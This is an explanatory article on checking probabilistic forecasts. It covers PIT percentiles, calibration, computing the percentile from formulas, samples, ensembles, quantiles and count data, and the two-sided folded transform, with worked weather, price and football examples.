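# Checking a probabilistic forecast by where the outcome falls: percentile checks and the two-sided transform

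## What does it mean to locate an outcome on a predictive distribution?

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the values that an unknown quantity might take. A point forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature is one number, say 18 °C. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over a range, with most of it near 18 °C and very little below 10 °C or above 26 °C. The distribution that a forecaster assigns to a quantity before anyone observes it is the *predictive distribution*. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) gave examples from outside meteorology, including the Bank of England's inflation forecasts and forecasts of portfolio values in financial risk management.

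Checking a probabilistic forecast is awkward because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is a single number. If the forecast was 18 °C and the temperature was 15 °C, the error was three degrees, but there is no obvious way to subtract 15 °C from a bell curve. One way to handle this is to find where the outcome fell on the distribution and express that position as a probability.

### From the distribution to the percentile

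Suppose the predictive distribution for tomorrow's high is normal, with a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Its cumulative distribution function, F, gives for every temperature y the probability of a high at or below y:

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y)

Here Y is tomorrow's high, still unknown, and y is any particular value. F rises from 0 at impossibly low temperatures to 1 at impossibly high ones. At 15 °C it is about 0.16, so the forecaster gives about a 16% chance to a high of 15 °C or less.

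Reading the same curve in the other direction gives a *quantile*. The p-quantile is the temperature at which F reaches p. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, define it as the smallest value y with F(y) ≥ p, which also covers curves with jumps or flat stretches. The 0.5-quantile is the median, here 18 °C. A *central interval* at level λ leaves probability (1 − λ)/2 in each tail, so it runs from the (1 − λ)/2 quantile to the (1 + λ)/2 quantile. For this forecast, the central 50% interval is 16.0 to 20.0 °C, and the central 90% interval is 13.1 to 22.9 °C.

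The next day the temperature peaks at 12.4 °C. The *percentile* of that outcome is the value of F at the outcome,

u = F(y),

which comes to 0.03. The forecaster had given only a 3% chance to a high of 12.4 °C or lower and a 97% chance to a higher one, so the day came out cold by the forecaster's own lights. A percentile of 0.5 would mean that the high landed on the median, with as much probability below it as above. A percentile of 0.97 would correspond to 23.6 °C, a day warmer than nearly everything the forecaster expected. (The two-sided value, v = |2u − 1|, keeps the distance from the median and drops the direction.)

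The value u is the probability the forecast gave to all temperatures up to and including the observed one. It is not the probability that the forecast was right, or the probability of the outcome itself, which is zero for any exact temperature under a continuous distribution.

The percentile does not depend on the units. In Fahrenheit the forecast has a mean of 64.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4, the outcome is 54.3, and u is still 0.03. The same holds for any strictly increasing change of scale, such as taking logarithms of a positive quantity, because the same part of the distribution stays below the outcome.

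### Forecasts from a model with uncertain parameters

Many predictive distributions come out of a statistical model whose parameters the forecaster knows only roughly. Suppose that highs in this kind of weather vary around some typical value θ with a standard deviation of 2.6 °C, and that past data x leave θ itself uncertain. A Bayesian forecaster describes that uncertainty by a posterior distribution π(θ | x), the distribution for θ after taking the data into account. Let it be normal, centred on 18 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The *posterior predictive distribution* is the average of the forecasts that the different values of θ would produce, with each value weighted by its posterior probability. As a density,

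p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | θ, x) π(θ | x) dθ.

The cumulative distribution function averages in the same way, so the percentile u is the posterior average of the percentiles that each value of θ would give. In the example, the two variances add (2.6² + 1.5² ≈ 3²), which gives the forecast already described.

In the lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the statistician Philip Dawid describes both this Bayesian recipe and a "plug-in" forecast, in which the forecaster estimates θ and treats the estimate as the true value. Here the plug-in forecast would be normal with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2.6 °C. The high of 12.4 °C would then have a percentile of 0.016 instead of 0.03, so ignoring the uncertainty about θ roughly halves the forecast probability of a day at least that cold.

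### Why percentiles should be uniform

The percentile is useful because of a short theorem. If the outcome Y is a random draw from F, and F is continuous, then U = F(Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. That is, P(U ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

For the proof, fix a p strictly between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, it equals p somewhere; let q be the largest value with F(q) = p. If Y ≤ q, then F(Y) ≤ F(q) = p, since F never decreases. If Y > q, then F(Y) > p, since q was the last place where F equalled p. So U ≤ p happens exactly when Y ≤ q, and

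P(U ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p.

In the weather example, the forecaster gave a 10% chance to highs of 14.2 °C or less. If that was correct, such highs occur on 10% of comparable days, which are exactly the days when u is 0.1 or less. The theorem is essentially this statement for every p. Statisticians call the step from y to F(y) the probability integral transform (PIT) and u the PIT value.

The theorem holds only if F is continuous. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software `scores`, gives rainfall as a common exception, because a rainfall forecast assigns positive probability to exactly zero. If a forecaster gives a dry day a 60% chance, F jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero, and no outcome can have a percentile below 0.6.

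### Pooling forecasts of different things

Whatever the shape of F, the percentile of a draw from it follows the same uniform distribution, so an assessor can check very different forecasts together. The temperature in the earlier example fell at percentile 0.03. If a forecast of annual inflation is normal with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 0.8 percentage points, and inflation comes in at 3.1%, the percentile is 0.77. If a forecast of the wait for a bus is exponential with a mean of ten minutes, and the bus arrives in four, the percentile is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33. The errors of 5.6 degrees, 0.6 percentage points and six minutes have no common scale, but the percentiles all lie between 0 and 1, and if all three forecasts were correct, each percentile is a draw from the same uniform distribution.

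The assessor also doesn't have to know the true distribution behind any outcome, because the percentiles are calculated from only the forecasts and the outcomes. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) observed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that nobody sees the true distribution even after the fact, and that it may change from one period to the next.

Pooling percentiles requires care because they may be dependent. The theorem fixes the distribution of each percentile but does not establish whether the percentiles are independent of one another. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, discusses a forecaster who assesses a very large number of seemingly unrelated quantities and then learns that 80% of them exceeded their assessed medians. If the forecaster regards the quantities as independent, each with an even chance of exceeding its median,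 then even with only 100 quantities the binomial probability of 80 or more doing so is below one in a billion. Dawid reports Harrison's 1977 conclusion that the forecaster should not have regarded the quantities as independent in the first place. Even when the quantities themselves are unrelated, their percentiles can be dependent because one person, with one set of habits, assessed them all.

### Calibration and sharpness

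*Calibration* is agreement between the predictive distributions and the outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen call a forecast calibrated if the observation cannot be told apart from a random draw from the predictive distribution. The version that belongs with the percentile is *probabilistic calibration*, the property that percentiles over many forecasts are uniform. Gneiting and colleagues state it for a long series in which nature draws outcome number t from a true distribution Gₜ while the forecaster issues Fₜ. The series is probabilistically calibrated if, as the number of forecasts T grows,

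(1/T) Σ Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) → p for every p between 0 and 1.

Each term in the sum is the true probability that an outcome lands at or below the forecaster's p-quantile. Individual terms may differ from p as long as their average does not, though stronger kinds of calibration have stricter requirements. Since Gₜ is not observed, in practice one calculates the share of percentiles at or below p. Gneiting and colleagues proved that this share converges to p if and only if the series is probabilistically calibrated, provided that the distributions are continuous and strictly increasing and that the dependence between outcomes fades as they get farther apart in the series.

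*Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who gives every April day the long-run distribution of April temperatures can be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who studies the weather map each morning can be too, and will have narrower, more useful distributions. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, two forecasters were both calibrated, but the central 90% intervals averaged 3.29 units in width for the one who knew the current state of the atmosphere and 4.65 for the one who knew only the long-run distribution.

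A single outcome cannot show that a forecast was miscalibrated, as Thorarinsdottir (2021) states in *Forecast evaluation I*. On the cold day, u was 0.03. A forecaster whose distributions are exactly right will see a percentile of 0.03 or less on three days in a hundred, or about eleven days a year, so you can't tell from that one outcome whether the forecast was bad. A central percentile is no more conclusive. If the high had been 18 °C, the forecast would have scored u = 0.5, but so would an absurd forecast with the same median and a standard deviation of 30 °C. An extreme percentile is still evidence against a forecast, and a percentile of one in a billion would make most people doubt the forecast rather than put the outcome down to luck. But a single outcome refutes a distribution by itself only if it falls in a range to which the forecaster gave zero probability.

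### How the transform came into forecasting

Statisticians used the transform to test hypotheses long before anyone used it to check forecasts. In the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Ronald Fisher showed how to combine the results of separate tests. In the passage, reproduced in Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012), Fisher takes the natural logarithm of a probability, changes its sign and doubles it. If the probability u is uniformly distributed, the result, −2 ln u, follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because it exceeds c exactly when u is below e^(−c/2), which happens with probability e^(−c/2), the tail probability of that distribution. Any number of such values can be summed. For the temperature, inflation and bus percentiles the sum is about 9.7. Three independent and correct forecasts would give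 a sum at least that large about 14% of the time, so the low temperature is not very surprising when considered together with the other two outcomes.

In *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n*, Karl Pearson (1933) proposed a test of whether a sample was drawn at random from a known distribution. In *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit*, Egon Pearson (1938) compared the proposals of Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman, and warned that intuitions formed on normally distributed data are little help in choosing a test for a uniform variable.

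Later writers usually credit the transform to Murray Rosenblatt, although Gneiting and colleagues trace it back at least to Karl Pearson. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952) added a version for several quantities at once. One takes the percentile of the first quantity on its own distribution, then the percentile of the second on its distribution given the first, and so on. If the joint distribution is right, the resulting numbers are uniform and independent. Rosenblatt had goodness-of-fit tests in mind, and noted the drawback that k quantities can be put in k! orders, each with its own transform, so an experimenter could try them all and keep the one with the most welcome result.

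Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed a "prequential" approach to statistics, a word that blends "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster issues a distribution for the next observation, sees the outcome, and then forecasts the one after. An assessor judges the forecasts only by the distributions issued and the outcomes observed, not by the theory behind the forecasts or by what the forecaster would have issued had events gone otherwise. Percentiles suit this rule because they depend only on the issued distribution and the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues trace the use of percentiles in judging forecasts to Dawid's paper and that of Diebold, Gunther and Tay.

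Diebold and colleagues brought the method to economics and finance. They argued for testing whether a forecast is correct instead of asking which of two forecasts is better. Users with different stakes can rank two wrong forecasts in opposite orders, but every user does at least as well with the true distribution as with any other. They proved that when each one-step-ahead forecast equals the true distribution given the past, the percentiles are independent as well as uniform, which extends Rosenblatt's result to time series. They preferred graphs to formal tests because a test that rejects uniformity and independence together does not show what went wrong. They recommended a histogram of the percentiles to check uniformity, and plots of the correlation between successive percentiles, and between their powers, to check independence.

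By 2007 this had become standard practice, and Gneiting and colleagues described its limits. They simulated four forecasters, only one of whom issued the true distributions, and all four produced nearly flat histograms, a result they called "disconcerting". In response, they separated several kinds of calibration that earlier work had not distinguished, and proposed that forecasters make their predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They tested the approach on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, and it clearly ranked three competing methods.

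## How is the percentile computed?

The percentile of an outcome y is F(y), but few forecasters provide F directly. They may instead provide a formula, a file of simulated outcomes, parameter draws from a Bayesian model, or a few quantiles. The method of calculation and the precision of the result depend on which of these is available.

### From a formula

When the predictive distribution has a standard form, software evaluates F directly. Suppose a forecaster predicts the price of a commodity in a year's time with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 100 dollars and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The logarithm of the price then has a normal distribution with mean ln 100 and standard deviation 0.5. If the price turns out to be 180 dollars,

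u = Φ((ln 180 − ln 100) / 0.5) = Φ(1.18) ≈ 0.88,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster had given a 12% chance to any higher price.

The percentile depends on the distribution's shape as well as its centre and width. This lognormal has a mean of about 113 and a standard deviation of about 60. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put a price of 180 at percentile 0.87, close to its percentile on the lognormal. But a price of 30 has a percentile of 0.008 on the lognormal and 0.084 on the normal, which is about ten times higher.

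Some distributions have a formula for the density but not for F. The analyst then integrates the density numerically up to the outcome. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, regard this as accurate enough for the purpose.

### From simulated outcomes

A forecaster who simulates an economy or a river has no density at all, only a list of possible outcomes. The natural estimate of u is the share of them at or below the actual one,

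û = k/S,

where S is the number of draws and k is the number at or below y. If 880 out of 1,000 simulated prices are at or below 180 dollars, û is 0.88.

Another 1,000 draws would give a slightly different share. If the draws are independent, k has a binomial distribution and the standard error of û is √(u(1 − u)/S). For u = 0.88, it is 0.010 with 1,000 draws and 0.032 with 100. The standard error shrinks towards the tails, but more slowly than the tail probability. At u = 0.01, it is 0.003 with 1,000 draws, nearly a third of u.

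Many simulations produce draws that are not independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the usual way to simulate from a Bayesian model, generates each draw by a random step from the one before, so neighbouring draws resemble each other. If 1,000 such draws carry as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard error at u = 0.88 is 0.023 instead of 0.010. Clustered draws also bias the pattern of percentiles over many outcomes, because they cover too little of the distribution and outcomes fall beyond all of them too often. If all the draws coincided, û could only be 0 or 1. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, therefore recommend thinning the chain, which means keeping only every tenth draw, say, so that the remaining draws are roughly independent.

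Sometimes no draw is as extreme as the outcome. If all 1,000 simulated prices are above the actual one, k/S is 0, but the forecaster didn't necessarily consider the outcome impossible. If the outcome's true percentile is p, the chance that S independent draws all land above it is (1 − p)^S, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/S. So with 1,000 draws, one can say with 95% confidence that u is below 0.003. This bound is better to report than zero, which would also make Fisher's −2 ln u infinite. Narrowing the range further requires either more draws or a curve fitted to the tail of the existing ones, and the result from a fitted curve depends heavily on which curve is chosen.

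### Ranks in a small ensemble

Producing thousands of draws is impractical for weather services, so they use an *ensemble forecast*, a set of runs of one weather model from slightly different starting conditions. There are typically 20 to 50 runs (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*). With so few, k/S is a crude estimate of F(y), but the outcome's rank among the runs can be checked exactly.

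If the forecast is right, the outcome and the S ensemble members are S + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each is as likely as any other to be the lowest, the second lowest and so on, so the rank of the outcome, k + 1, is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to S + 1. With 20 members, for example, the outcome will be lower than all of them on about one day in 21 even when the forecast is perfect. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) note in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that atmospheric scientists commonly treat a uniform rank as a variant of probabilistic calibration.

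Several conventions turn the rank into a number between 0 and 1. One is k/S, as before. Another is (k + ½)/(S + 1), which never reaches 0 or 1. A third is to pick a random point between k/(S + 1) and (k + 1)/(S + 1), which makes the result exactly uniform if the forecast is right. For an outcome above 17 of 20 members, these give 0.85, 0.83, and a random number between 0.81 and 0.86.

The differences are small but can show up in a histogram. In a simulation in the `scores` tutorial, a perfect forecaster issued 100-member ensembles, and the lowest of the 20 histogram bins was still slightly too high. This happened because k/S has 101 possible values, with six (0 to 0.05) in the lowest bin and five in each of the others. The lowest bin should therefore contain 5.9% of outcomes and the others 5.0% each.

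The outcome can also tie with members of the forecast, as when a day is dry and eight of the 20 members are dry too. Arnold and colleagues break such ties at random. To keep the ranks uniform, the outcome must be equally likely to take any of the ranks that it and the tied members occupy, which here are 1 to 9.

### From a Bayesian model

The output of a Bayesian model is usually a list of parameter values θ₁, …, θ_S drawn from the posterior distribution. (The posterior should come from data that exclude the outcome, because an outcome that helped to fit the model pulls the forecast towards itself.) One way to get the percentile is to simulate one outcome from each θᵢ and count as above. If the model has a formula for F once θ is known, there is a better way, which is to evaluate the formula at the outcome for every draw and average:

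û = (1/S) Σ F(y | θᵢ).

As S grows, averaging and counting converge on the outcome's percentile in the posterior predictive distribution. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of building a forecast from posterior draws and favoured averaging, because simulating outcomes adds noise for no benefit. Counting is still necessary when F(y | θ) has no formula, for example when the quantity of interest is a complicated function of what the model describes.

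An example shows how much averaging reduces noise. Suppose outcomes vary normally around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior for that mean is normal, centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The predictive distribution then has standard deviation √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so the exact percentile of an outcome of 2 is Φ(2/1.25) = Φ(1.6) = 0.945. With 1,000 independent posterior draws, the standard error of this estimate is 0.0072 by counting and 0.0026 by averaging. Counting would need nearly eight times as many draws to be as precise. Averaging is also better in the far tail, where it gives a small positive number and counting gives zero.

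A plug-in forecast treats the mean as known to be 0, which raises the percentile to Φ(2) = 0.977. The forecast probability of a value above the outcome falls from 5.5% to 2.3%, so the same outcome looks more than twice as unusual.

Leaving out the uncertainty makes the percentile more extreme because of the shape of F. Suppose the mean were either 0.75 or −0.75, with equal probability. In the first case the outcome is 1.25 above the mean and its percentile is 0.894; in the second it is 2.75 above and its percentile is 0.997. The average is 0.946, compared with 0.977 when the mean is fixed at 0. Moving the mean 0.75 towards the outcome lowers the percentile by 0.083, while moving it the same distance away raises it by only 0.020, because little probability is left in the tail.

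The gap widens if the standard deviation is also uncertain. Tesso and Vehtari note that the predictive distribution of a normal model with unknown mean and scale is a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Suppose a forecaster has five past observations and the next one falls two sample standard deviations above their average. Plugging in the estimates again gives 0.977. With the standard non-informative prior, the full calculation uses a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, stretched by √(1 + 1/5) to allow for the uncertain mean, and gives 0.929. This makes an outcome at least that high about three times as likely as under the plug-in forecast.

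In practice, this matters mostly when data are scarce. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, studied statistical corrections to daily, seasonal and annual weather and climate forecasts, which analysts often have to estimate from few past cases. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates made the forecasts more reliable, and they attributed the improvement to the tail probabilities. Plug-in percentiles are still common in software. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models*, a guide to plots for checking fitted models, uses them throughout and warns that ignoring this uncertainty is enough to cause small departures from uniformity.

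Averaging over the posterior does not guarantee exact long-run frequencies either. For standard models, the predictive probabilities generally differ from the true frequencies by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and the size of the difference depends on the prior (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026, *The predictive discrepancy*).

### From a few quantiles

Forecasters often publish only a few quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs, which collected predictions of cases and deaths from many research groups, used this format. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that it takes a great many simulated draws to describe the tails of a distribution well, and that a few quantiles can describe them more compactly.

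Suppose the commodity forecaster had published these five numbers instead of the lognormal formula:

| Level | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (dollars) | 44 | 71 | 100 | 140 | 228 |

The actual price of 180 lies between the 75% quantile (140) and the 95% quantile (228), so u is between 0.75 and 0.95. A more precise value requires an assumption about how the forecaster would have spread the 20% of probability between those two prices.

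Analysts usually assume that the probability is spread evenly between the two known points on F, which makes F a straight line there. The price is 45% of the way from 140 to 228, so u is 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.84. A straight line on a logarithmic price scale gives 0.85. Interpolating on the guess that the distribution is lognormal gives 0.88, which is correct because the distribution is in fact lognormal. None of these methods works beyond the outermost quantiles without a further assumption about the tail, so for a price of 300 dollars we know only that u is at least 0.95.

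The same approach works for histogram forecasts. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) add up the probability in all the bins below the outcome, then add a proportional share of the bin that contains it. Suppose an economist gives a 40% chance to inflation below 2% and another 40% to inflation between 2% and 3%. If inflation is 2.3%, then u is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.52. Unless we assume the probability is spread evenly within that bin, u could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80.

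Arnold and colleagues proposed a way to check many such forecasts without interpolating. For each outcome, they record the two ends of the bracket, here 0.75 and 0.95, and call the pair the *quantile PIT*. Confusingly, the "upper" quantile PIT is the smaller number. If the forecasts are calibrated, the lower ends should tend to be lower than uniform values and the upper ends higher. For every p, at least a share p of the lower ends should be at or below p, and at most a share p of the upper ends should be. When the published levels are evenly spaced, as with deciles, the two ends are always the same distance apart.

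The bracket loses no information for checks at the published levels. For example, an assessor can count how often the price was at or below the 75% quantile over many forecasts without knowing anything about the distribution between the published quantiles.

### Counts and other outcomes with jumps

So far the distributions have been continuous, apart from the dry days. For counts, such as goals in a match or cases of a disease, F rises in jumps. Suppose a forecaster predicts a football team's goals with a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The probability of no goals is e⁻² ≈ 0.135, and the next few values are as follows.

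| Goals | Probability | F just below the outcome | F at the outcome | Mid-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.135 | 0.406 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.406 | 0.677 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.677 | 0.857 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.857 | 0.947 | 0.902 |

F(y) cannot be uniform here, since it can take only the values in the fourth column and a few higher ones. It is also too high on average because it includes the whole probability of the observed value. For this forecast, it averages 0.60 instead of 0.50, even if the forecast is exactly right. An assessor who treated these numbers as ordinary percentiles would conclude that the team keeps scoring more than predicted. The `scores` tutorial shows the same mistaken conclusion with a quantity that, like rainfall, is never negative and is often exactly zero. A perfect forecaster appeared to under-predict, with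 about 19% of outcomes in the top tenth of the percentile scale, until the calculation accounted for the jump at zero.

If the team scores no goals, the percentile could be anywhere from 0 to 0.135. There are three common ways to turn such a range into something one can plot.

The *randomised percentile* is a random point in the range,

u = F(y−) + V · (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the value of F just below the outcome and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a count, F(y−) is simply F(y − 1). If the forecast is right, the result is exactly uniform. The ranges for 0, 1, 2, … goals lie end to end and fill the interval from 0 to 1, and each range is as long as the probability of its outcome. The match selects a range with probability equal to its length, and V then selects a point evenly within it, which is the same as choosing a point evenly from the whole interval.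 The guide to regression models follows Dunn and Smyth's 1996 version of this formula, and for a continuous forecast it reduces to F(y).

The formula is easy to get wrong. The help page for *pit_histogram_sample*, a function in the scoringutils package, gives F(y) instead of F(y − 1) as the starting point. With that formula, the percentile for a goalless match would fall between 0.135 and 0.271, and the percentile for a match with three goals could be above 1, which is impossible.

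A drawback of randomising is that two people with the same forecast and outcome get different answers. One may report 0.01 for the goalless match and the other 0.13. This mostly averages out over hundreds of matches, but for a single match the random number has little value, so it is better to quote the range.

The *mid-point version* replaces V with ½, which gives 0.068 for no goals. The result is reproducible, and the percentiles average exactly 0.5 when the forecast is right. However, they vary too little, because using the mid-point removes the variation within each range. For the Poisson forecast, the variance is about 5% below that of a uniform variable, which hardly matters. For a coin toss, the percentile can only be 0.25 or 0.75, and the variance is 25% too low. Percentiles that cluster near the middle are a sign of forecasts that are too wide, so someone checking for this could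 mistake the low variance for a fault in the forecast.

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a histogram that needs no random numbers. Instead of placing each outcome at one point, the method spreads it evenly over its range. Write Fᵢ(v) for the share of outcome i's range that lies at or below v:

Fᵢ(v) = 0 if v is below the range, 1 if v is above it, and (v − F(yᵢ − 1)) / (F(yᵢ) − F(yᵢ − 1)) in between,

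where F is the forecast for that outcome. Averaging over all n outcomes gives a curve F̄(v). In a histogram with H bins, the height of bar h is F̄(h/H) − F̄((h − 1)/H).

With ten bins, the goalless match contributes 0.1/0.135 = 0.74 of an outcome to the first bin and 0.26 to the second. A match with three goals has a range from 0.677 to 0.857, so it contributes 0.13, 0.55 and 0.32 to the seventh, eighth and ninth bins. Randomising repeatedly and averaging the histograms would give the same result. This method is the default for counts in scoringutils. Paul and Meyer wrote a version for the R package surveillance, and their version warns the user if the forecaster gave zero probability to a count that then occurred.

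The histogram describes a collection of forecasts, so it does not give a percentile for any single match. Resin and colleagues discuss another approach that avoids randomising, called *double PIT calibration*. It compares the values of F(y) with the distribution they should follow, given the jumps in F, rather than with a uniform distribution.

### Why a crowd's point forecasts are not a predictive distribution

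Counting how many people's predictions are below the outcome is problematic, even though a list of those predictions looks much like a list of simulated draws. In its 2025 survey, for example, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the coming year, including the best score that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with the survey's organisers, reports that the best score at the start was 35%, the median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%.

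Each prediction is one respondent's central guess and leaves out that person's uncertainty, so the share of respondents who predicted 82% or less does not give the percentile of the outcome. The spread of the predictions measures how much respondents disagree, and people can agree closely about something they all find very uncertain. If all the respondents had thought the score would be around 62% but could easily be 20 points higher or lower, they would all have written 62%. The predictions would then have had no spread, and any outcome above 62% would have had a percentile of 1.

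An ensemble of weather forecasts also consists of single numbers, but meteorologists vary the starting conditions so that each run gives a possible outcome. The rank check can show whether they got the amount of variation wrong. By contrast, nobody chose the survey respondents to represent the range of possible Cybench scores.

Computing a predictive distribution from a crowd requires each person's whole distribution. A simple way to combine them is to average the individual percentiles Fᵢ(y), just as one averages over posterior draws. Using only people's central guesses leaves out their individual uncertainty and makes the distribution too narrow, as a plug-in estimate does. Suppose, as an invented example, that the central guesses are normally distributed around 62% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each person's own uncertainty is also normal with a standard deviation of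 10 points. An outcome of 82% is then at percentile 0.977 among the central guesses, but at 0.921 in the combined distribution, which has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points.

The survey let people express their uncertainty by adding an 80% interval to each forecast. The Cybench score was 82%, 20 points above the median forecast, but 70% of the 130 valid intervals contained it.

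## What does the two-sided transform show about one outcome?

A percentile records how far an outcome fell from the median and on which side. Sometimes only the distance matters, for example to someone who wants to know whether a forecaster's ranges are wide enough. The *two-sided value* keeps the distance and drops the side:

v = |2u − 1|.

The two-sided transform v is 0 when the outcome is the forecast median and approaches 1 in either tail. The cold day with u = 0.03 has v = 0.94, and so would a warm day with u = 0.97. Recovering u from v therefore requires knowing which side of the median the outcome fell on. Below the median, u is (1 − v)/2, and above it, u is (1 + v)/2.

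| Percentile u | Two-sided value v | 1 − v | Where the outcome fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | On the median |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Lower end of the central 50% interval |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Upper end of the central 80% interval |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Upper end of the central 98% interval |

The third column is the *two-sided tail probability*,

1 − v = 2 min(u, 1 − u),

which is twice the probability in the smaller tail. For the cold day it is 0.06, because the forecaster gave a 3% chance to a high of 12.4 °C or less and another 3% to a high of 23.6 °C or more. Statisticians know this number as the doubled p-value. (A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed; here the hypothesis is that the predictive distribution is right.) Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, reports that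 Fisher defended the doubling in a 1946 letter, on the ground that departures in either direction deserve equal prior weight.

Papers and software use both scales, so it helps to check which one a value is on. A value of 0.05 means the outcome is almost at the median on the v scale, but at percentile 0.025 or 0.975 on the reversed scale. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) uses v and calls it the folded PIT. Säilynoja and colleagues use the reversed scale in their test of uniformity to measure how far a count lies in either tail of a binomial distribution.

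### The smallest central interval that contains the outcome

For a continuous, strictly increasing F, an outcome lies inside the central interval at level λ exactly when

(1 − λ)/2 ≤ u ≤ (1 + λ)/2.

Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 turns this into −λ ≤ 2u − 1 ≤ λ, which is the same as v ≤ λ. So v is the level of the smallest central interval that contains the outcome. The cold day was just inside the forecaster's central 94% interval, which runs from 12.4 to 23.6 °C, and outside every narrower central interval.

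The same inequality shows that v is uniform whenever u is. The values of u that satisfy it form a stretch of length λ, so a uniform u falls there with probability λ, and P(v ≤ λ) = λ. (The converse fails: if every outcome fell below its median, v could still be uniform.)

If the forecasts are right, v exceeds 0.94 on 6% of days, or about 22 days a year. That is twice as often as u falls below 0.03, because v is also high on equally unusual warm days. Outcomes very near the median are just as rare, with v below 0.06 on 6% of days. The average value of v is 0.5, so a typical outcome lies around the edge of the central 50% interval, not at the middle of the distribution.

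When u is estimated from simulated draws, its sampling error carries over to v. Folding doubles the standard error, and near the median it also biases the estimate upward, because v cannot be negative. With 100 independent draws, an outcome exactly at the median gets an estimated v of about 0.08 on average, although its true v is 0.

When F has a jump at the outcome, v has a range of possible values, as u does. For the football team that was expected to score twice and didn't score, u lies between 0 and 0.135, so v lies between 0.73 and 1. For a dry day that had a 60% chance, u lies between 0 and 0.6. That range includes the median, so v could be anything from 0 to 1, and we learn nothing about the outcome's distance from the centre. Randomising the percentile before folding it keeps v uniform. Kulinskaya points out that doubling the smaller tail without randomising can give impossible answers.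 On the dry day, the probability of an outcome at or below zero is 0.6 and the probability of one at or above zero is 1, so twice the smaller is 1.2.

### Ten outcomes

Suppose a forecaster has made ten forecasts, and the outcomes, sorted from low to high, fell at the following percentiles.

| u | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
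| v | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Six of the outcomes were above the median and four below, and the average percentile is 0.556, so there is little sign that the forecasts are too low or too high. The average of v is 0.616, compared with 0.5 for correct forecasts. The outcomes therefore tended to fall farther from the median, in both directions, than the forecaster's distributions implied. With only ten outcomes, though, chance could produce a gap of that size.

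### Distance in probability, not in units

The two-sided value v is twice the probability between the median and the outcome, so it runs from 0 to 1. It does not measure the size of the error. For the temperature forecast, whose standard deviation is 3 °C, errors of 3, 6 and 9 °C give v = 0.68, 0.954 and 0.997. If the standard deviation were 1 °C, an error of 3 °C would give 0.997.

Unlike the percentile, v stays the same even under a change of scale that reverses the order of the outcomes. If a forecast of a car's fuel use in litres per 100 kilometres gives a percentile of u, the same forecast in miles per gallon gives 1 − u, and v is the same in both units.

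### The median may not be the most likely value

A small v means that the outcome fell near the forecast's median, as measured in percentiles. It is also a rough sign that the forecaster thought the outcome likely if the forecast is a normal distribution, where the median is also the peak of the density, but it can be badly misleading about this for other shapes.

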